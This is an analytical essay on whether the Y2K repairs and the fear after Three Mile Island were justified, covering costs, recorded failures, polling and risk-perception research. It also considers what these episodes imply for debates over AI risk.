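Widening a date to four-digit years also meant changing the stored records and any other program that read them. Programmers could avoid this with a method called windowing, which kept the two-digit year and added a rule for guessing the century. If the rule had a pivot year of 30, for example, the program read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It could then correctly calculate the term of a loan made in 98 and due in 03 as 2003 − 1998 = 5 years. But the same rule will read 2030 as 1930, so the repair works only for dates through 2029. Two programs with different pivots can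 also read 35 as different years, one as 1935 and the other as 2035. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of both problems.

The cheapest repair was to set the computer's clock back. The committee thought this was the usual method abroad. Setting the clock back 28 years would keep the weekdays right, since 1972, like 2000, was a leap year that began on a Saturday.

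Programmers tested their repairs by setting the date forward on a copy of the system and running it past midnight. Federal guidance was for agencies to test each program alone, then with others, and finally across all the systems a task passed through. The Navy rehearsed the date change during battle group operations in 1999.

Testing was necessary partly because repairs caused new faults. Y2K repairs led Manatee County, Florida, to send out water bills with wrong data. In Milwaukee, a telephone company's Y2K software update introduced so many errors into the government listings that the company had to reprint that part of the directory.

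### Who pushed for the repair, and what it cost

The federal government started slowly. A House subcommittee held the first hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and later graded agencies on report cards. The work then sped up. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, shows that 21% of critical systems at the 24 main departments and agencies were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% were ready by December 1999. These percentages are rough because some agencies had never counted their systems. The Defense Department, for example, did not know before Y2K how many critical systems it had.

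Congress held more than 100 hearings on Y2K in four years and passed two laws to remove legal obstacles. The first, in October 1998, limited the liability of companies that disclosed information about their Y2K problems in good faith, so that they could warn one another. The second, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures.

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998. Under John Koskinen, it set up more than 20 working groups, each bringing together a federal agency and an industry's trade associations. This was useful because the industries depended on one another. A bank with perfect software still needed electricity and telephones, so banks, power companies and telephone companies began to check each other's progress. The council watched for failures around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, according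 to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), and closed after the leap day.

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, or around $360 per person and about 1% of a year's national output. The federal government's share was $8.34 billion. Other estimates of the American total ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. Nobody had agreed on what to count, and many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Some of the money bought new computers that the owners would have needed within a few years anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was lower than the total spent.

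### What failed

The table gives some of the American failures that the GAO and the Senate committee recorded.

| System | What went wrong | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military intelligence satellites | A ground station could not process their data | Backup procedures covered the main needs until 3 January |
| Medicare | Health providers sent in at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 | Medicare's contractors returned the claims |
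| Wind-shear warnings for aircraft | The system stopped at eight sites | It was working again in about two hours |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Staff dispatched officers manually until 19 January |
| Oregon welfare and child support | A data system failed | Some payments were a day late |
| Louisiana Medicaid | A system for checking eligibility rejected 29 February as a date | It was down for about ten hours |

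Some shops charged customers' credit cards twice because they had not installed a free software update. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900. But in CBS News's poll of 2 January 2000, only 1% of adults, or about seven people in a sample of 707, said they had experienced a Y2K problem.

The committee's list for other countries is longer and includes some worse cases. A system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its power generation by 45%. A boiler pump failed in the Russian Far East, and 8,900 people lost their heating. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. At a Japanese university, a machine that measured bone density got patients' ages wrong.

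The committee could not check every case or confirm that Y2K had caused it. Its list includes a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, with no cause given, and trouble with emergency calls in Minneapolis that followed a system upgrade on 30 January. But the list omits some failures, because companies had no reason to publicize mistakes they had corrected. The official international website listed no incidents for 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, where reliable news services had reported many.

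### Evidence that the repair prevented serious harm

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It based this on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999, when the risks of doing too little seemed "too dire". That supports the decision to spend the money, given what people knew then, but does not show that disaster would otherwise have followed. The committee was also judging a campaign it had helped to lead. Koskinen went further in January 2000, saying experts had convinced him that without further work after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end".

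The committee's own evidence makes that hard to believe. The most frightening forecasts depended on failures of hard-to-reprogram microchips inside equipment such as power stations and lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate for these chips was 2–3%. After tests in the last months of 1999, it was 0.001%. With roughly 50 billion chips in the world, projected failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000. Many of the medical devices on the committee's list had no fault worse than printing the wrong date.

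In ordinary software, however, the Y2K fault was real and common. According to the President's Council, more than 70% of companies said in surveys taken before the date change that they had already had Y2K glitches. The companies had fixed these glitches without the public noticing.

The January failures also show what happened to unrepaired software. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an update and lost access to all its accounts. A large bank or welfare agency that had done nothing would probably have had the same problems, affecting millions of people.

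Some of the people who did the work have described what they found, including readers who commented on *Y2K*, a blog post that Quiggin, a sceptic, wrote 25 years later. One had been a software engineer for medical laboratories in Australia and recalled faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Samples spoil, so a breakdown would have ruined some tests and delayed others. Another had checked systems for an Australian Y2K project and found no serious fault, but thought that welfare payments would have failed without the project and that correcting them would have taken "hours or days but probably not longer".

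These memories are anonymous, and people tend to think well of their own work, but the claims are modest and fit the failures that did happen. Without the repair, Americans would probably have had a few weeks of missing payments, wrong bills and paperwork done by hand, with real danger in some hospitals. Nothing in the record suggests that society would have collapsed.

### Evidence that much of the spending was needless

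John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, made the fullest case against the Y2K repairs in *The Y2K scare* (2005). The paper argues that most of the money was wasted and that governments could have known this by mid-1999. Quiggin thinks they should have repaired only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, such as aircraft navigation, and left the rest until something broke. He calls this "fix on failure", and it is how organisations deal with most software faults. He had argued much the same in newspaper columns in 1999, so the paper also defends his earlier position, though that position was risky to take before 1 January 2000.

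Part of the argument is that failures in 1999 could be used to predict failures in 2000. Many programs had to handle dates in 2000 well before the year began, because they made forecasts or the financial year started early. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of all Y2K failures to happen during 1999, which left nearly twice as many for 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, which by the same ratio implied that none would fail in 2000.

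The calculation is less certain than it looks. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5% (e⁻³), and another five or six would have been expected in 2000. Many organisations had also already repaired their systems, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 partly reflects the work that Quiggin thought unnecessary. The argument is stronger for badly prepared organisations, because some of them had also started their 2000 financial year without serious trouble.

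Quiggin's explanation of why so many people overspent is more convincing. A manager who suggested waiting for failures would get little credit if nothing broke and most of the blame if something did. Checking everything was safe either way, because a quiet New Year would look like success. The risk of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, especially in the United States. They explain why offices checked their fax machines and microwave ovens. One of the blog's readers remembered filling in a compliance report for a calculator program that didn't use the date. But incentives to overspend don't show how much of the $100 billion was excessive.

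### The countries and firms that started late

The best test of whether the Y2K repairs were needed is what happened to those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Italy had no national disruption, and there was no widespread disruption among the many small American businesses that surveys had found unprepared.

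Automated systems did fail in Italy, in the courthouses of Naples and Venice as well as the court in Bari, and about 20 small-town governments had problems. Senator Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that embarrassment had kept some of the trouble abroad out of the press, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could have kept a payroll error quiet, but a blackout in Rome would have been public knowledge.

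Defenders of the repair reply that the late starters used work done elsewhere. By then, software companies had written the updates, and American engineers had developed tools for finding faulty dates and published what they learned. International companies had repaired their foreign branches and pressed local suppliers to do the same. The Senate committee also thought outsiders had underestimated how much work was done in the last two months of 1999. Koskinen thought about half of the 120 delegations at the United Nations' first Y2K meeting, in December 1998, weren't sure why they were there. By the second meeting, six months later, nearly all of the more than 170 countries attending had begun a serious national effort.

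Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices, as the public had heard, someone still had to check the ones in Italy, whatever Americans had learned. He adds that if using repairs developed elsewhere worked so well, Australia should have waited and used them too.

The first answer works well against the forecasts about microchips but much less well for packaged software. One company can write an update that protects a million customers, and a shop in Milan can install it without knowing how it works. Banks and ministries still had to repair programs they had written themselves, though borrowed tools could speed up the work. The second answer may be right for Australia, but it can't be right for every country, because somebody had to write the updates first, and the United States had a quarter of the world's computers.

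Small firms also depended on larger ones, and could safely wait until something broke to fix it partly because firms like banks had fixed their systems beforehand. A shop whose accounting program fails can use paper for a week if the bank, the power company and the telephone company are still working, and it can find a technician if everyone else's computers haven't failed on the same morning.

Italy is also a better example of Quiggin's policy than of doing nothing, since by his own account Italians limited their repairs to critical systems. Their experience is therefore good evidence that a country could repair its most important systems, skip most of the others and come to little harm. It provides almost no evidence about what would have happened if they had left the critical systems alone.

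The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Replying to readers, Quiggin agreed that Y2K was "a big deal" for big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and that the repair succeeded. His complaint was about everyone else, such as the small-business owner who had to pay an instant expert. It was almost certainly worth paying to repair critical software, but not to check every device in every office. Nobody properly studied how the $100 billion was divided between the two, so the split is unknown. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its government accounted for the program in 17 pages without trying to compare costs and benefits.

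### How Americans changed their minds

Right after the date change, most Americans credited the repair. By 2024, most thought the problem had been exaggerated.

| | CBS News | YouGov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 2 January 2000 | 11–28 January 2024 |
| Sample | 707 adults, at random by telephone | People aged 30 and over, in an opt-in online survey of 1,000 adult citizens |
| Credited the repair | 63% ("time and effort spent fixing them") | 14% ("a serious problem which was effectively managed") |
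| Doubted the danger | 32% ("not serious to begin with") | 68% ("an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources") |
| Neither | 5% | 18% |

Part of the difference comes from the answer choices. Someone who thought that Y2K was a moderate problem and that programmers had fixed it could easily choose the first answer in 2000. In 2024 that person had to call the problem either "serious" or "exaggerated", and neither quite fits. The samples also differ, since anyone under 42 in 2024 had been too young for the 2000 poll.

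Even so, opinion must have moved a long way. If everyone who was unsure in 2024 had chosen "effectively managed", that answer's share would have been 32%, half the share who credited the repair in 2000. YouGov also asked how much concern people had expressed before 2000, and 57% said too much, 25% the right amount and 4% too little. At least 11% therefore called the problem exaggerated without saying people had been too concerned.

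The 68% also don't seem firmly committed to their view. More people in the same survey approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled Y2K, which is hard to reconcile with believing that they wasted money. About half said that Y2K had caused no disruption at all, although it had caused hundreds of small disruptions. People who remembered being worried were more likely to say that the problem had been well managed (25%) than people who hadn't been worried (9%), but most of the worried group also called it exaggerated.

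### The preparedness paradox

Many engineers would explain the change by the preparedness paradox, in which successful precautions make a danger seem never to have been real. Soon after the date change, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) illustrated the paradox in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* with a story about a German town that heard, just before the year 1000, that the new era would bring rats. The town hired rat preventers at great expense. When no rats appeared, the town's leaders felt ashamed of the scare and called the preventers in to explain the bill.

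The paradox describes a real mistake. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Y2K was a serious danger. If the repairs were good enough to prevent even a serious danger, the New Year was certain to be quiet either way, so the quiet should not change that person's estimate.

But the story doesn't show there were ever any rats. A town that was never at risk would have had the same quiet New Year, even if the preventers it hired were frauds. Anyone who sells precautions can use the paradox as an excuse. Quiggin complained that defenders of the Y2K repairs were bound to claim success whatever happened.

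Countries that did little to prepare can help show whether Y2K was averted or exaggerated, which is why the argument over Italy matters so much. To use invented numbers, suppose the probability that the danger was serious starts at a half, and that a serious fault would have had an 80% chance of causing visible trouble in these countries. If they stay quiet, the probability that the danger was serious falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or about 17%. If repairs made elsewhere had cut the chance of trouble there to 40%, it falls only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1), or about 38%. The quiet in Italy is therefore real evidence against a serious danger, though repairs made elsewhere weaken it.

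The paradox also doesn't explain the polls well on its own. On 2 January 2000, Americans already knew that nothing much had happened, and they credited the repair by two to one. If a quiet New Year were enough to make people dismiss the danger, they should have dismissed it then. They probably still remembered a year of news about programmers at work, and as those memories faded, they remembered only that no disaster had happened. None of these polls was taken between 2000 and 2024, so they can't show when opinion turned.

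People may also have been especially willing to give credit that weekend. CBS News asked the same sample why there had been no terrorist attacks over New Year, and 59% credited the government's precautions while 32% said the threat hadn't been serious. The split was almost identical for Y2K, although the evidence on the two dangers was very different. Many respondents were probably expressing general trust in precautions.

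### Who compares AI with Y2K

People who compare AI with Y2K usually assume that the Y2K threat was exaggerated. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, a column on a conservative website, Strom (2026) suggests that somebody planned the AI panic in advance, while admitting that there is no direct proof. Smith (2026) makes the comparison in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, a column that favours modernising, "but safely". On the left, Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but says that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now making money from anxiety about AI.

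The computer scientist Daniel Lemire also brings up the Year 2000 bug. In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", though possibly true, and notes that people with strong credentials believe it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places AI in a longer series of alarms. He recalls leaders who thought after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and scholars who thought in the 1970s that nuclear war was coming. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who are certain of doom, but they are weaker evidence against the claim Mueller is answering, that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If humanity had faced ten independent dangers of 10% each, it would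 still have had about a 35% chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁰). The historical record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, gave a more careful account of repeated alarms in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which covers fears for young people from radio in the 1940s to social media. The cycle begins when a new technology spreads and people become alarmed about its effect on children. Politicians then turn to scientists for answers instead of acting. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Good evidence takes years, and before it arrives, a newer technology draws the public's attention and the cycle starts again.

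Today's worries about children and chatbots fit Orben's cycle well. Y2K fits badly, since people were afraid of old software, and engineers had to finish the work by a set date whether or not scientists had agreed on anything. The fear of extinction fits only partly, because many of the warnings come from people who build the technology. The cycle is meant to explain why research arrives too late to be useful. It would work the same way for a harmful technology as for a harmless one, so fitting the cycle doesn't show that a fear is wrong.

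### Why AI is a different kind of problem

Y2K had a known date, so people could set budgets, measure progress and find out who had been right. AI risk has no such date. A person who predicts catastrophe "eventually" can't be proved wrong, so Lemire's complaint is fair. But the lack of a date is also a practical problem for those who think the danger is real, because they have no deadline for finishing the work.

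Engineers also understood the Y2K fault. They could point to the line of code that would fail, and they could set a computer's clock forward to watch it fail. AI researchers can test only existing systems, and one of their main disagreements is how far the results apply to more powerful systems that haven't been built yet.

People agreed on how to fix Y2K because they understood the fault, and Democrats and Republicans could share the credit for supporting the repair. By contrast, *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump, the Chinese authorities and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, dismissed their fears as scaremongering. Trump and Huang made their case together in a call on stage at a conference (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).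 Even people who worry about AI have no fix equivalent to Y2K's four-digit year.

The difference in incentives may matter most. A bank that ignored Y2K would have lost its records and customers, so it had good reason to pay for repairs, and its rivals were paying for them at the same time. An AI company that slows down on its own bears the whole cost and may lose its place to a competitor, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Quiggin showed how managers' incentives led to too much precaution against Y2K. AI companies' incentives mostly encourage too little, although a researcher or campaigner loses as little by exaggerating the danger as a Y2K consultant did.

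A sceptic can argue from these differences that expert forecasts about AI should be even less reliable than those about Y2K. Experts greatly overestimated the damage from Y2K, even though it was a known fault that engineers could see in the code, and the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate. This is a better argument than a list of past scares, and it does count against precise forecasts of doom, but unreliable forecasts can also be too low. The experts overestimated the chip failures while they were guessing, and corrected the estimate once they had tested the chips. Fear of Y2K fell among specialists and the public as the evidence came in. With AI, the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown in 2026, after their systems had become far more capable. They may be wrong or have commercial motives, but the history of Y2K gives no reason to expect their fears to fade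 by themselves.

Neither side of the Y2K debate can apply its conclusion directly to AI. AI could be dangerous even if most of the Y2K repair was wasted, and if the repair succeeded, it did so under conditions that don't hold for AI. Quiggin distinguishes failures that people can fix afterwards from those they can't, and that distinction does apply to AI. Bad tax advice from a chatbot can be corrected later, like a wrong water bill, and waiting for complaints may well be cheaper than checking everything in advance. A weapon designed with AI, or a system that escapes human control, could do its damage before anyone had a chance to fix it.

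Quiggin also recommended appointing official sceptics and evaluating precautions properly afterwards. For AI, that evaluation would have to start early. If regulators require safety tests, they could record what each test found and what the company changed as a result. Then, if nothing terrible happens, people in 2050 could use those records, rather than their memories, to judge whether the precautions were needed.

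## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Unlike the feared Y2K disaster, a serious nuclear accident did happen. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Very little radiation reached the public, but American utilities did not order another reactor for about 30 years. Many supporters of nuclear power blame public fear for that.

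### What failed, and how it affected people's health

The accident began at about 4 a.m., according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed, but its core still gave off heat. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, while the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed, so cooling water escaped as steam without the operators knowing.

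No gauge showed how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high, and thought the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency water supply and turned off the main cooling pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and the core overheated.

The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural radiation there gives 100 to 125 a year. The highest dose anyone at the edge of the site could have received was under 100 millirem. The usual rule of thumb is that if people each received 100,000 millirem, 5% of them would die of cancer as a result. By that rule, an average of 1 millirem across 2 million people would cause about one death (2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.05). Roughly 400,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could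 detect the difference.

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh concluded that the radiation release had negligible effects on physical health. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, a medical review, does note small increases in the risk of lung cancer and leukaemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected in some counties. Nobody has established that the accident caused the extra thyroid cancer, and it almost certainly didn't if the official doses are right.

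Some residents have never accepted the official dose estimates. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, a 2020 paper, notes that hundreds of them described reddened skin, hair loss, nausea and vomiting. Radiation normally causes such symptoms only at doses more than a thousand times the official maximum. Researchers have matched over a dozen of these reports to the weather at the time, but the conventional view is still that radiation from the accident did no discernible harm.

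A presidential commission found that the main health effect was mental distress. People had reason to be distressed, since they were being told contradictory things. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, titles its chapter on Thursday "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and its chapter on Friday "Going to Hell in a Handbasket".

### Opinion before and after the accident

Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls taken in the nine months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared for a while in the autumn, when the presidential commission published its report. In January 1980 it was 12 points.

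Opinion therefore seems to have followed the news. Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs, argued that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of reporting on them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Harris figures fit his argument well, although reporting that autumn also included new information about what had gone wrong.

Americans' views on the safety of nuclear plants hardly changed. The share who told Harris that the plants were "not so safe" rose only 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident, to 30%. Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident to fit what they already believed. Supporters could point out that nobody had died, and opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

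Americans also still wanted the energy. In 1979, they named energy shortages as the country's most important problem more often than anything except inflation, according to *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history of the polling from the Roper Center published by HuffPost. Only 23% wanted to close all nuclear plants, and 60% did not.

As with AI, poll results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Between 67% and 75% of respondents supported a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were resolved, but only 21% to 26% opposed new licences if the government required better safety standards.

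Most Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant nearby before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978, Harris found 56% opposed to one in their community and 35% in favour, and another poll found virtually the same split shortly after the accident. Gallup reports that opposition to a plant in the respondent's area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979. Given the Harris result, most of that rise probably came before the accident.

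The table shows opinion on nuclear power in general and on a plant nearby. Pollsters changed their questions over the years, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Period | Nuclear power in general | A plant nearby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the accident | 69% approve of new plants (CBS News, 1977) | 45% against, 42% not against (Gallup, June 1976) |
| Just after it | Supporters of new plants lead by 1 point (Harris, 1979) | 60% against, 33% not against (Gallup, April 1979) |
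| After Chernobyl | 34% approve of new plants (CBS News, 1986) | 73% against, 23% not against (Gallup, June 1986) |
| After Fukushima | 43% approve of new plants, 50% disapprove (CBS News, March 2011) | 62% oppose, 35% support (CBS News, March 2011) |
| Latest | 61% favour using nuclear energy, 35% oppose (Gallup, March 2025) | 53% oppose, 45% favour (Gallup, March 2026) |

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the recovery

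In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in the worst nuclear accident in history. According to HuffPost, 62% of Americans then opposed building more plants, the first time a majority had done so. The CBS News figures above skip nine years, so it is less clear how much of this change was due to Chernobyl. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who studied decades of these polls, seems to have described the change in two ways. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), he wrote that Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and Chernobyl "crystallized opposition". But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that in his analysis, opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl had little effect.

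*Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm that specialises in the subject, also describes only a slight, brief drop after Chernobyl. Chernobyl probably mattered less than the 1977 and 1986 polls suggest. Some of the fear of reactors may have been fear of bombs.

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Americans found that accident harder to dismiss as a foreign problem. In 1986, 55% had thought American plants were safer than Soviet ones, but in 2011 only 24% thought they were safer than Japanese ones, according to Pew Research Center (2011). In CBS News polls, approval of new plants was 14 points lower than in 2008. Yet a Gallup poll taken a few days later found that views on building more plants had changed little from ten years earlier. Both results can be right, because support had risen during the 2000s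 and CBS News was comparing 2011 with a year when support was much higher.

In a CNN poll after Fukushima, 57% approved of nuclear energy plants but 53% opposed building more of them, according to The Democratic Strategist, a political blog. At least 10% must have both approved of nuclear plants and opposed building more, so approval on the general question doesn't necessarily mean support for new plants.

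In 2016, five years after Fukushima and at a time of cheap gas, support for using nuclear energy fell to 44%. It recovered to 61% by March 2025, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* In the latest poll, Gallup (2026), which asked about priorities among energy sources, 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019. Pew Research Center found that support for expanding nuclear power had risen by about 15 points in both parties since 2020.

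*Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), from the advocacy group ecoAmerica, reports that an even higher share, 81%, thought it important to use nuclear energy "together with wind and solar" to help provide affordable electricity. Someone who mainly liked wind and solar could easily have agreed. The trend since 2018 is more useful. Worries about safety and waste have generally eased, while cost remains a major concern.

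Americans are still less likely to favour a nuclear plant in their area than nuclear energy in general. *Public: Nuclear Plants OK, but Not Around Here* (Carlson, 2004) reported a Gallup poll in which 56% favoured nuclear energy and 37% favoured a plant in their area. The recent figures are 61% and 45%, so the gap has narrowed only from 19 points to 16. Fewer people now oppose a local nuclear plant than an AI data centre, which seven in ten oppose, according to Gallup.

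Men and women disagree about having a nuclear plant nearby more than Republicans and Democrats do. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 67% of women and 38% of men opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

### Why the public and experts ranked the danger differently

Americans rated nuclear power as very dangerous even before Three Mile Island. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the study's method and reports a near-exact replication.

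Participants who judged risk put the 30 items in order by the risk of dying. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest against it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. All participants then rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
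- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

The researchers looked for scales that rose and fell together across the items, and found two groups. Hazards that people thought catastrophic also tended to score high on dread and fatality, a combination the researchers called dread risk. Hazards that seemed new and involuntary, with delayed effects, also tended to seem poorly understood, and the researchers called this combination unknown risk. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of almost every scale.

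Slovic and colleagues also gave the list to experts in risk assessment. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the experts rated nuclear power much as the public did on the nine scales. They could agree that a reactor accident might be catastrophic and still call nuclear power fairly safe, because their rankings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year.

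League members thought nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they feared a disastrous one. Suppose one technology kills 10 people every year, and another kills nobody for 999 years and 10,000 in the thousandth. Both average 10 deaths a year, but a few decades of records would reveal only the first technology's average. Nobody had run a reactor for long enough to know whether a disastrous year would come once in a thousand years or once in fifty. Distrusting the experts' average was therefore not irrational, though that doesn't show that the public's ranking was right.

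Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people's views had changed little by 2013. Nuclear power's average risk score was 64, second only to handguns at 77. Motor vehicles scored 50, although they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Dread influenced the scores more than it had in 1978.

### AI on the same scales

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies this kind of research to AI. Academic experts on AI saw it as less risky and more useful than the public did. The study measured perceived risk, benefit and overall value, but not Slovic's two factors, dread and the unknown, so its results can't be used to compare AI with nuclear power on those factors.

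AI would probably score high on unknown risk, because it is new, much of the harm people expect would come later, and specialists disagree about it. Its dread score would depend on which kind of AI people had in mind. People mostly use chatbots by choice, and few would expect one to kill large numbers of people at once. An AI that escaped human control would pose an involuntary, catastrophic and fatal risk, like the reactor accident people imagined in 1978. But most Americans in YouGov's 2026 survey didn't describe themselves as scared, which suggests that they don't yet dread AI on a gut level. Researchers could measure how much people dread AI by having them rate chatbots, AI weapons and superhuman AI separately.

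The method has weaknesses that would also affect a study of AI. Its samples have been small and unusual. Fox-Glassman and Weber, for example, recruited only 83 people, all online. The researchers chose the nine scales, so a quality they left out, such as trust in the company running the plant, could not show up as a factor. Dread is also a doubtful explanation of fear, since someone may call nuclear power dreadful because they already dislike it.

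Another problem is that the researchers averaged everyone's ratings before looking for patterns, which cancels out personal disagreements. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) tested 382 people on a list with newer hazards, including fake news on the internet. They found the two factors in the averages but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. The two factors therefore describe hazards' shared reputations better than they describe how any one person decides what to fear.

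Sokolowska and Rey found a much stronger pattern in individuals' answers. People who saw more benefit in something saw less risk in it. This could help explain why support for nuclear power has moved with energy prices. Cheap gas in 2016 may have made reactors seem less necessary and therefore less safe, even though it did not make them more dangerous.

### Why utilities stopped building reactors

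Orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident. Rosa notes that the last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 on. The main reason was weak demand. Until 1973, electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis, growth fell to 3% or less, and at 3% doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the 1980s no longer needed many of them.

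The cost of borrowing rose too. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at the start of a ten-year project would owe about $1.6 billion at the end at 5% interest, and $3.1 billion at 12%. Delays were therefore very expensive, and the accident caused more of them because the NRC ordered changes to plants already half built.

Shoreham, on Long Island, is the clearest case of fear stopping a reactor. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, which gave local opponents something close to a veto. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning. The utility had finished the plant for about $6 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it without running it commercially.

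Cost remained a problem after public support recovered. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Defenders of nuclear power say that strict rules raised the price and that American companies had forgotten how to build reactors during the long gap in construction. Fear may be partly to blame for both. But it can't explain why the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019. Its owner shut it because it was losing money against cheap gas. In 2024 the owner announced a plan to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

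Weak demand and high costs probably account for most of the collapse in orders. Fear seems to have had more effect on plants under construction and on how long the industry took to recover.

### Whether the fear did harm or good

The reactor at Three Mile Island switched itself off, but the core melted anyway, and the public escaped harm mainly because a thick containment building held most of the radiation. In 1989 the British journalist Henry Fairlie gave the safety system too much credit when he argued against the fear that followed the accident. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that the "fail-safe system worked", that there was "a scare, but no disaster", and that scare coverage had then almost paralysed American nuclear power.

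Fairlie's larger point is stronger, because utilities burned coal in place of some of the reactors that were never built. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each one that replaced coal would have prevented roughly 200 deaths and millions of tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Nobody knows how many would have replaced coal. Some of the cancelled plants would have had no customers, and others would have replaced gas, which is much cleaner than coal.

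One argument that the fear was justified is that the industry had ignored earlier, less dramatic warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water at first. That reactor was running at low power and the operators found the fault in time, but no effective warning about the incident reached Three Mile Island.

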